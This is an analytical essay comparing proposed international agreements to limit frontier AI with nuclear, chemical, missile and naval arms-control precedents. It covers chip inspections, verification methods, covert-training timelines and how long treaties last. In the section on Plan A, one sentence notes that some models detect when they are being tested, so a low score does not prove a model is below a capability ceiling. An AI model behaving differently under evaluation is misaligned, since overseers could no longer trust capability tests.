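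Congress has gone further with challenge inspections, which members of the chemical treaty have no right to refuse. The 1998 American law that carries out the treaty lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If an AI treaty left room for similar laws, either founder could keep inspectors out of the data centre that the other most wanted to see.

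## Whether compliance could be checked

A right to inspect is useful only if inspectors know what to look for and how often. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors decide both using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for normal manufacturing losses. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

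### Counting nuclear material

To account for nuclear material, a plant's operator takes the amount present at the last stocktake, adds deliveries, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with what is on the site. Inspectors check the records and measure samples, while seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Plants that handle powders and liquids can never measure them perfectly, so some material is always unaccounted for, and someone can try to hide small thefts within the measurement error.

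The time between inspections depends on how fast someone could turn stolen material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. For highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA 2025). It cannot do this without access, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026, a year after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors had still not been able to examine the damaged facilities. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*, Iran has for now turned down talks on resuming inspections and has recently admitted inspectors only to its Bushehr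 power plant.

Money and politics also affect the choice of a significant quantity. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Governments choosing how many AI chips an inspector may overlook would face the same pressure to pick a number they could afford to enforce.

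Accounting works only for material that inspectors know about, so Iraq was able to hide its programme. The Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997, is meant to help inspectors find the rest. Countries that accept it must report research on the nuclear fuel cycle, including research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make sensitive equipment, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*. Inspectors may also collect environmental samples outside declared sites. They usually give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit, or two hours when they are already at the site for other work, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021).

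Even with these powers, it takes a long time to establish that a country is hiding nothing. At the end of 2024, 137 countries had both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA was satisfied that 75 of them had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For another 61, it could vouch only for what they had declared. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) describes the scale of this work in 2025, when the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

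### Missiles and chemical plants

Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors began by checking each other's declared lists of missiles and bases. They then watched crews destroy the missiles, and could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first. A team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country but did not name the site until after it landed. The host country then had nine hours to take the team there.

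American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years. The factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked like a banned missile's, so the inspectors were allowed to check any departing vehicle large enough to carry the banned missile. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Utah. This method, called portal monitoring, would suit data centres because inspectors could watch the exits without learning much about the work inside. But an AI chip fits in a bag, so they would have to search people as well as lorries.

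The Chemical Weapons Convention covers an industry too large to watch continuously. Inspectors stayed at the plants that destroyed chemical weapons while the work went on, but ordinary chemical companies receive only occasional visits, usually with two to five days' notice. Before the pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year, out of roughly 5,000 open to inspection. They check that a plant is making what its government declared.

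A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can go anywhere in a member country, including places the government never declared. The host gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. This rule is much stronger than the one in MIRI's draft, which gives the United States and China a veto. But no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a powerful state.

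The host country can also delay and restrict a challenge inspection. It has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and it may then cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. These delays and restrictions do limited harm to a chemical inspection, because traces of a nerve agent can remain on walls and in drains. In a data centre, however, the computers are the main evidence, and an operator could erase them in far less than 108 hours.

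### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

Negotiators spent more than six years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. A group of experts had already listed 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that some could be useful in combination. Talks began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits chosen at random, and let inspectors investigate suspected violations.

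In July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. The US government argued that the inspections would not catch or deter cheats and would risk exposing the secrets of its biological defence programme and of drug companies. In December it proposed to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the group never resumed its work.

The two American objections, that the inspections were too weak and that they were too intrusive, can both be true of biology. The equipment that grows vaccines can also grow weapons, and a laboratory can turn a tiny sample into a large stock within weeks. A brief visit may therefore reveal nothing about weapons, while a visit thorough enough to settle the matter would expose legitimate secrets. This is the same problem as Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for AI.

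### Finding the chips

Inspectors for an AI agreement would have to find out where the chips are, whether anyone is using known chips to train a forbidden model, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines the methods available for the first two tasks. It assumes that leaders strongly want an agreement but that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to get around it.

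Inspectors could locate chips with methods that already exist. Governments would report their data centres and keep a register of who owns each chip. Inspectors would then visit, look for a random sample of the registered chips, and install cameras to check that nobody removed any. The IAEA warns that a nuclear plant operator could hide a theft by borrowing material from another plant for the day of an inspection. The chips' unique identifiers would help inspectors detect the same trick.

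Newly made chips are the easiest to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions already in use are harder to track because nobody has kept a central record of them. Scher and Thiergart are sceptical about searching for secret data centres. Satellites can show new buildings but probably not whether they contain AI chips, and a government could hide AI chips among ordinary computers. They think a search for buildings may be effective if inspectors only need to find sites with more than about 50,000 chips, but MIRI's limit is 16 chips.

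Chips could also show where they are by replying to messages from a trusted server, which times each reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a chip cannot seem closer to the server than it is. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think the chips in use when they wrote were probably not secure enough against a determined government. They expected this method to take two to four years to develop.

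American officials could try some of these checks before any treaty exists, to enforce their limits on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established. It classes two other methods as new: measuring signal delays to check where chips are, and the simpler method of asking owners at short notice to return particular chips. Export enforcement would be a useful trial, but easier than a treaty, because the seller can refuse further chips to a buyer who does not cooperate, whereas the United States and China would have to inspect each other as equals.

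### How long hidden chips would need

The number of chips that inspectors can afford to miss depends on how fast the missing ones could train a forbidden model. A simple formula gives an estimate:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Meta reported utilisation of about 40% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

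A government that hid 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about 29 days. This assumes the chips run at about 40% of full speed, together performing 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. With the 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored, the same run would take about five years at 40% of full speed, or two years at full speed.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
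|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

The table serves the same purpose as the IAEA's conversion times. If inspectors think a country could be hiding 1,000 chips, they have about a month to find them, the same period the IAEA allows for highly enriched uranium. If 10,000 chips could be missing, no schedule of visits would be frequent enough, and the agreement would have to prevent the loss.

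The formula leaves out several things that would slow a cheat down. Developers usually run many experiments before the main training run, and some runs fail. Chips break and need replacing. If the cheat spread the chips among many buildings to avoid notice, the chips would exchange data more slowly and utilisation would probably fall.

The formula also leaves out factors that would help someone cheat. Newer chips are faster than the H100, and an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with less precise arithmetic. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability. A government could also start from a stolen or older model and do only further training, which MIRI's draft limits separately. The formula doesn't account for whether a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be dangerous, so its estimate of how long the limit would hold isn't an estimate of how long people would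 be safe.

A cheat could also divide 1,000 chips among 63 sites, with no more than 16 at any of them. Scher and colleagues anticipated this, and their definition covers any networked cluster above the limit, wherever its parts are. They also limit the cluster's total memory to that of 16 H100s, 1,280 gigabytes, so that nobody can evade the rule with slow chips that have large memories. Both provisions make evasion illegal, but they would not help an inspector detect it after finding 16 chips at one of the sites.

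### What known chips are doing

Declared data centres pose a different problem, because people would go on using them for permitted work. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours a year, so a forbidden run of that size could take less than 0.1% of its annual capacity. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for nearly everything the chips did.

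Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register of their computing jobs. Inspectors would rerun parts of some jobs in a separate data centre that both governments trusted. If the results matched, the operator had described those jobs truthfully. After enough checks, the operator could argue that too few chip-hours were left for a forbidden run. The main obstacle is the trusted data centre, since both governments would have to let it run some of their most secret software. No such data centre existed when they wrote.

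A less intrusive method limits the flow of data between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mainly send out short pieces of text. An operator could give 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need an agreement soon, because it requires only small changes to existing equipment. The slow link might prevent uses that involve a lot of data, such as making videos.

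But the limit on data would not be enough for MIRI's low threshold. By the same formula, a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months. The groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would need some way to check what each group had been doing.

Other methods rely on signs such as how much electricity a chip uses. These signs are easy to fake, because a cheat could train more slowly to look like an ordinary service. The methods would work better if an inspector saw the code once while measuring the power, then compared later readings with that pattern. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to check a whole data centre at the link between its computers and the outside world, so that inspectors would watch one connection instead of thousands of chips.

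In the longer run, each chip could share a sealed case with a small secure processor that recorded or restricted the chip's work. Opening the case would disable the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not built a secret weakness into the device, and establishing that may take longer than the engineering.

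Plan A gives inspectors more to check, because its ceiling applies to what a model can do as well as to the computing behind it. They would have to know that they were testing the same model the company used, and that the tests revealed its full ability. Secure hardware could help with the first requirement. The second is a scientific problem, and Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody can yet put an upper limit on what a model can do. Some models also detect when they are being tested, so a low score does not prove that a model is below the ceiling.

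### Searching for forbidden research

Research is the hardest activity to check, because much of it needs little equipment. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that developers came up with about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the capacity that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

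The difficulty is smaller than this suggests. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a covert group would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful. Scher also expects a ban to discourage most people. The paper's informal estimate, which Scher calls speculative, is that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

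Scher lists 28 methods for checking a ban on research, and a few of them are ready to use. Governments could protect and pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could interview researchers, and intelligence agencies could look for secret hiring or chip rentals. Several employees of an AI company could regularly sign statements that the company was doing no banned research, though this would not stop a skilled cheat.

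Other methods need more work. AI systems could read all the code at a former AI laboratory and alert human inspectors only when they found something suspicious, which would protect most of the company's secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. MIRI's draft also includes a search for unfamiliar algorithms in permitted training runs. This would prevent a covert group from exploiting its discoveries in the biggest data centres, but not on its own hidden chips.

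Most of the precedents Scher cites for these methods are American laws and practices. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. This shows that companies can work with an inspector in the building, but it is much weaker evidence that a government would admit a rival's inspectors to its best laboratories. The Additional Protocol is a closer precedent because countries that accept it tell an international agency about some of their nuclear research, though they may continue the research after declaring it.

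Automation could make a ban on research easier or harder to check. If AI systems do most of the research, a covert project will need only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model, and will no longer have to recruit rare specialists who might talk. But monitoring AI systems would raise fewer objections than monitoring people, because a government could use the monitoring of people as a cover for political repression. Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify a ban. The list of methods, like the 21 measures that experts proposed for biological weapons in 1993, would give inspectors something to try, but it doesn't establish that governments would let them.

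### Methods that exist and methods still in development

Most of the times in the next table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024. These estimates assume strong political support and run from the start of serious work.

| Check on AI | Closest earlier practice | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Declarations under nuclear and missile treaties | Under 1 year |
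| Counting chips at declared sites | INF and IAEA inspections | Under 1 year |
| Watching the exits of data centres | Portal monitoring under the INF Treaty and START I | Under 2 years |
| Seals and cases that show tampering | IAEA seals | 1–5 years |
| Locating chips by signal delay | None in the treaties compared here | 2–4 years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | None in the treaties compared here | Small changes to existing equipment |
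| Secure processor beside each chip | IAEA seals and cameras, in part | Up to 2 years, then about a year to produce and fit |
| Security built into new chips | None in the treaties compared here | 3–5 years |
| Re-running jobs in a trusted data centre | None in the treaties compared here | No firm estimate |
| Interviews with researchers | Chemical weapons inspections | Ready |
| Automated review of code | None in the treaties compared here | No firm estimate |

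The checks that resemble earlier ones mostly involve counting objects and controlling access to sites. Inspectors have done this for decades, and the main new difficulty is that chips are small and numerous. Checks on what the chips compute have much weaker precedents. A nuclear inspector can identify plutonium by measuring it, but an AI inspector would have to tell a forbidden calculation from a permitted one on the same machine, when the operator might be disguising the forbidden one.

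Plan A's timetable puts a deal in 2029, so work on a method that takes four years to develop would have had to begin in 2025. In June 2026, Scher said that checks on chip use still needed substantial research. The plans could start without the new devices if governments accepted more visits, more cameras and some access to code, which Scher and Thiergart say can often substitute for missing technology. The most intrusive inspections would then come in the first years of the agreement, when the United States and China would have the least reason to trust each other.

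## How long agreements between rivals lasted

American inspectors last visited a Russian nuclear base under New START in March 2020, nine years after the treaty took effect. The two governments then paused inspections because of the pandemic, and Russia never agreed to resume them. Even good verification methods help only while both governments allow them, and the plans for AI need governments to keep allowing them.

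*A Narrow Path* needs 20 years, and MIRI's draft may need several decades. Plan A needs the least time. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios that it would spread development over "maybe a decade or so". But the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

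### How six agreements ended

The table counts from the day each set of limits took effect to the day it expired or a main party left.

| Agreement | Began | Ended | Lasted | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | August 1923 | December 1936 | 13y 4m | Japan gave notice because it wanted a navy equal to the American and British ones |
| ABM Treaty | October 1972 | June 2002 | 29y 8m | The United States left to build missile defences |
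| INF Treaty | June 1988 | August 2019 | 31y 2m | The United States left, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
| START I | December 1994 | December 2009 | 15y | Expired as planned |
| New START | February 2011 | February 2026 | 15y | Expired, three years after Russia suspended its participation |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 | May 2018 | 2y 4m | The United States left, calling the deal too weak |

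Five of the six agreements lasted at least ten years, but only the ABM and INF treaties lasted at least twenty. START I and New START together covered 31 years, apart from a 14-month gap between them. Plan A's decade is therefore well within what rivals have managed. The 20 years in *A Narrow Path* would be longer than most of these agreements lasted, and a 40-year halt would outlast every agreement in the table.

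Some of these agreements stopped working long before they ended. The INF Treaty's inspections finished on schedule in 2001. American officials said that in 2008 Russia began flight-testing a missile the treaty banned, but Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty. The two countries had a joint commission for such complaints, but Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* calls it ineffective at handling them.

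Russia suspended New START in 2023. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* attributes the suspension to Russia's wish to keep American inspectors out, while Astral Codex Ten attributes it to tensions over Ukraine. The explanations are compatible, since Russia was fighting a country that the United States was arming. Russia said it would still respect the limits on warheads. It later offered to do so for a year after the treaty expired, but Trump declined, saying he wanted a wider agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military research centre, argues that by then the expiry date mattered less than the collapse of the political conditions for a new treaty.

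Messmer (2026) points out in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that the United States and Russia now have no agreed limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in more than 50 years. Knox (2026) estimates in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that each could add hundreds of weapons within weeks and that their deployed forces could double within a few years. Governments would have far less time than this to react if an AI agreement collapsed after a long build-up of compute.

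### Governments that left openly

Like the AI plans, the Washington Naval Treaty limited an expensive technology that rivals were racing to build. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy less. The five countries scrapped ships and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but battleships took years to build and were hard to hide.

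The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but not the number of cruisers below 10,000 tons, so navies competed by building many of these cruisers until another treaty restricted them in 1930. Japanese naval officers increasingly resented the smaller fleet the treaty allowed their country. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave, and by 1938 the United States, Britain and France had raised their own limit on the size of a battleship. A cap on AI training could similarly shift competition to better algorithms, or to giving existing models more computing time for each answer.

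Japan could leave the treaty without breaking it, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty. President Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the country needed defences against missiles from states such as North Korea. President Trump left the Iran deal despite the inspectors' favourable reports. Friedman makes the same point about Plan A, that monitoring can show whether a government has broken a rule but gives it no reason to keep accepting the rule as leaders, technology and relative power change.

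The United States made three of the four decisions to leave agreements. Plan A assumes that the American government chooses well. A deal lasting from 2030 to 2040 would have to survive at least the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and a 20-year halt would have to survive about five elections.

The legal form of an agreement may help it survive. Deep Cuts considers binding treaties the most stable kind of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave, and notes that the ABM Treaty guided American policy for more than two decades. The Iran deal, a political commitment, ended soonest. Open-ended treaties may also do better than those with an expiry date, because a government has to decide to leave them. The ABM and INF treaties had no expiry date, and each lasted about twice as long as START I or New START. But with so few cases, the difference could easily have another cause.

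The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would also be open-ended, under Article XV. A country that left would have 12 months to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines or disable them permanently. It could still be attacked afterwards if it worked on superintelligence. None of the six agreements in the table required a departing government to give up what the agreement had limited. The draft treaty's rule would discourage leaving, but it could also encourage cheating, since a government that wanted superintelligence would lose its chips if it announced its withdrawal.

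### Why the nuclear and ozone treaties have lasted

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since March 1970. It originally had a term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. The Montreal Protocol has been in force since January 1989. Both may have lasted because of their large memberships, their enforcement or the small burden they place on most members.

A large membership helps a treaty survive a departure. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and the other members carried on. A bilateral treaty ends when either party leaves. But the Washington Naval Treaty had five members and still collapsed when Japan left, because the others would not accept limits that Japan did not share. An AI agreement could probably survive the loss of a country with few chips, but it could not survive the loss of the United States or China, however many others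 had joined.

Enforcement explains whether countries comply with an agreement better than it explains how long the agreement lasts. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions helped bring countries in and keep them in. But the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any inspectors, even though the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. New START had inspections but lasted only 15 years.

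The explanation that agreements last when they place little burden on their members fits more of the cases, especially if it includes how that burden changed over time. The ozone treaty became easier to keep as companies developed substitutes for the banned chemicals. Most NPT members did not want nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers could keep theirs. The agreements that ended had often become more of a burden. The naval treaty restricted Japan more as its ambitions in Asia grew, and the ABM Treaty restricted the United States more as missile defence came to look more useful.

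Two older treaties began with few members, so they help to separate the effect of membership size from the effect of how much members gave up. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had three founders and is still in force. The Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent, took effect in 1961 among 12 countries, including both superpowers. Rivals have kept these promises for more than 60 years, but they could still test nuclear weapons underground and had little military use for Antarctica.

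The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University has analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021. Some limits last because the rivalry ends. In 1817, less than three years after British troops burned the White House, Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes. The agreement is still in force, but for most of the time since then, neither country has had much reason to break it.

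A ban on superintelligence would probably seem like a bigger sacrifice each year, as people learned what more capable AI could do for them. Plan A handles this better than a full halt would, because it allows more capable AI every few years and gives other countries a share of the wealth. A government that broke the deal would risk losing those gains.

A common danger might also hold rivals together when an agreement demands large sacrifices. MIRI's *The Coalition* compares its proposed agreement to military coalitions in which rivals, or even countries already fighting each other, join forces against a shared threat. Britain and the Soviet Union formed such an alliance against Germany. Their 1942 treaty was supposed to last 20 years, but they became opponents soon after Germany's defeat, and the Soviet Union cancelled the treaty in 1955.

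The danger from superintelligence would not disappear in the same way, which supports MIRI's comparison. But if a ban succeeded, no one would see the disaster it was meant to prevent, and after 15 years new leaders might conclude that their predecessors had exaggerated the danger.

### The odds that Plan A would fail

The 48% estimate that Friedman reports comes from *Deal Decline*, a supplement to Plan A by one of its co-authors. Another co-author rounds it to about 50% in *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*. The estimate covers serious deterioration as well as collapse, so the chance of complete collapse is lower.

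If the risk were the same every year, 48% over ten years would mean about 6.3% a year. The chance of the deal surviving without serious damage would be

- 52% after 10 years
- 27% after 20 years
- 14% after 30 years.

The real risk would probably vary over time. It might be highest at the start, when inspections were new and distrust was greatest, and rise again as the gains from breaking the agreement grew.

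Past agreements failed at a somewhat lower rate. Two of the six in the table failed within ten years, by a standard close to the supplement's. The Iran deal ended, and New START lost its inspections. A higher estimate for Plan A is reasonable because it requires more of governments than any of the six did.

The co-author who rounds the figure to 50% concludes that a complete halt, which would take longer, is worse than Plan A. This does not quite follow from the estimate alone, since even a halt that fails can give people more time. At 6.3% a year, a halt planned for 20 years would last about 11 on average, and a slowdown planned for ten would last about seven. The case for the shorter plan therefore also depends on how well people would use the time and how dangerous the world would be after an agreement collapsed.

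*five counterintuitive insights from plan a* argues that five well-used years could reduce the risk more than a ten-year pause with weak AI systems, because researchers might learn little from those systems about the dangerous ones. It estimates a 95% chance of a great future if countries carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% with a ten-year slowdown that relies only on strict compute caps, and 20% without a slowdown. A badly run slowdown could be worse than none, because it could use up political support and leave the world with more chips. These are one planner's judgements about their own proposal, but they explain why Plan A aims to use a decade well rather than try to hold a deal together for longer.

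### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

An AI agreement could also fail even if every government obeyed it. START I's limit of 6,000 warheads allowed about as much destruction in 2009 as in 1994, but a fixed limit on FLOP allows more capable AI as algorithms improve.

If algorithms improve by the same factor every year, then

effective training = permitted FLOP × (yearly gain)^years

where effective training is the number of FLOP that would have been needed for the same result when the agreement began. At a threefold yearly gain, a cap that never changes permits 3⁵, or 243, times as much effective training after five years. At sixfold it permits 6⁵, or 7,776, times as much. A run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be worth about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first case and 7.8 × 10²⁷ in the second. GPT-4 took somewhat more than 10²⁵.

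The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Over five years, this range compounds to a gain of between about 20 and 4,100 times.

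Sixfold is a little above that range, but the true rate could be that high now. The study ended before developers made large gains by training models to reason at length before they answer. It also measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are.

A stricter initial cap would not help for long. A cap ten times lower delays any given level of effective training by about two years if the annual gain is threefold, and by little more than one year if it is sixfold.

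### Lower thresholds or slower research

Governments could lower the cap each year to cancel out the improvement. If the gain were threefold each year, MIRI's cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years.

The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall. At the threefold rate, it would drop from 16 H100s to five after about a year and to one after two and a half years. At the sixfold rate, it would reach one in about a year and a half. The best gaming graphics cards ran at roughly a fifth of an H100's speed in 2025, so at the threefold rate they would need monitoring after about four years. Lowering the thresholds can therefore protect a short agreement, but over 20 years it would mean monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

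Slowing the research itself has a much larger effect. The table shows how much effective training a fixed cap would permit, relative to the first day of the agreement. "Half speed" means research takes two years to make the progress it previously made in one.

| Progress in algorithms | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 7,776 times | 60 million times | 3,700 trillion times |
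| Threefold a year | 243 times | 59,049 times | 3.5 billion times |
| Threefold, slowed to half speed | 16 times | 243 times | 59,049 times |
| Threefold, slowed to a tenth | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 times |

Nobody knows whether such gains could continue for 20 years, so the largest numbers are not forecasts. Even so, a long halt cannot rely on a fixed cap alone unless progress slows greatly.

The evidence does not settle how much progress would slow. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, which might suggest the bottom row, but progress would probably fall by less than effort because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first. Barnett found that about half of the innovations in two leading models needed very little computing, which is closer to the half-speed row. If that row is right, it would take ten years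 instead of five for MIRI's cap to permit 243 times as much effective training, and governments would still have to lower the thresholds.

Plan A also tries to hold back algorithms, but its openness helps covert projects copy them. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* estimates that if companies published all their research, covert projects could use about 38% of the world's total progress in AI. Keeping auditors and researchers in near-complete isolation would reduce that share to about 7%, but the public would learn almost nothing about safety.

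In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter who prefers strict limits on compute thought such limits could provide 15 to 30 more years in many scenarios. If algorithmic progress kept tripling effective training compute every year, the total increase over 15 years would be about 14 million times. The estimate is believable only if a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress considerably, as the commenter expects.

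Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials, working in each other's laboratories, both learned of an algorithm that could produce superintelligence with very few chips. The officials might keep it secret from everyone else, but either government could then use it without the other knowing. The agreement would last only if both governments feared superintelligence enough not to use the algorithm, even when they believed the other might.

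## Which steps have no precedent

Defending MIRI's treaty in August 2025, Scher claimed only that its measures "have been done before to some extent". Some of them have much closer precedents than others. American and Soviet officials counted each other's missiles for decades, but no government is known to have put the computers its economy runs on where a rival could destroy them.

The table grades the main steps in the plans by precedent. "Done before" means rival states have taken much the same step with something they valued. "In part" means states have done something similar but gave up less, acted in easier conditions or completed only some of it. "Not found" means no close example is known, though one may exist.

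| Step | Plans that need it | Grade | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare equipment and let a rival count it | MIRI, Plan A | Done before | INF Treaty, START I |
| Admit a rival's inspectors to factories | MIRI, Plan A | Done before | INF Treaty |
| Deny technology to countries that stay out | MIRI | Done before | Cold War export controls |
| Pause before there is a treaty | Plan A | Done before | Nuclear test pause, 1958–1961 |
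| Build a joint laboratory with rivals | *A Narrow Path* | Done before | ITER |
| Ban something nobody has built | *A Narrow Path*, MIRI | In part | Treaties on space, the seabed and blinding lasers |
| Give up a technological lead | MIRI, Plan A | In part | Washington Naval Treaty |
| End a profitable product | *A Narrow Path*, MIRI | In part | Montreal Protocol |
| Check what a rival's machines are doing | MIRI, Plan A | In part | IAEA monitoring |
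| Keep costly limits for 20 years or more | *A Narrow Path*, MIRI | In part | ABM and INF treaties |
| Let others attack a member that breaks the rules | MIRI, Plan A | In part | Cyprus guarantee treaty, 1960 |
| Ban a line of commercial research worldwide | *A Narrow Path*, MIRI | Not found | Asilomar pause, nuclear secrecy |
| Give a joint laboratory a monopoly | *A Narrow Path* | Not found | Proposed in 1946, never built |
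| Deter a nuclear-armed rival's project by threatening sabotage | MAIM | Not found | Attacks on Iraq and Iran |
| Put data centres where a rival can destroy them | Plan A | Not found | Demilitarised Rhineland |

Most steps that states have taken before involve counting equipment or refusing to sell it. Scher and colleagues note that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 weapons factories. They also cite CoCom, a committee through which Western countries kept semiconductors and other goods with military uses from the communist bloc. The harder steps require states to give up something they want or expect to want.

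### Bans on things nobody had built

Governments have several times banned a weapon before anyone deployed it. In each case they kept other ways of doing much the same job.

| Treaty | What it bans | What its members can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Keep forces everywhere else |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit, bases on the Moon | Fire nuclear missiles through space, use military satellites |
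| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor away from the coast | Carry them in submarines |
| Blinding lasers protocol, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Use lasers to aim weapons or damage sensors |

The superpowers gave up very little in space and on the seabed. A bomb in orbit would have been harder to aim and maintain than a missile in a silo, and a launcher on the ocean floor is easier to find than a submarine. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that could carry a warhead partway round the Earth in orbit, and the US government accepted that this did not break the space treaty. The laser protocol required somewhat more. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people, and the Pentagon cancelled it in the month governments agreed the protocol.

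BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes an extract in which Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, explains why some bans hold. Governments find it easier to give up a weapon when they are unsure how useful it would be. Simple rules also work better than complicated ones. In the Second World War, European armies kept to "no gas" but not to limits on bombing cities. A ban based on a weapon's purpose can survive changes in technology better than one based on a numerical limit, so the 1995 protocol on laser weapons covers any laser designed to blind, whatever its power.

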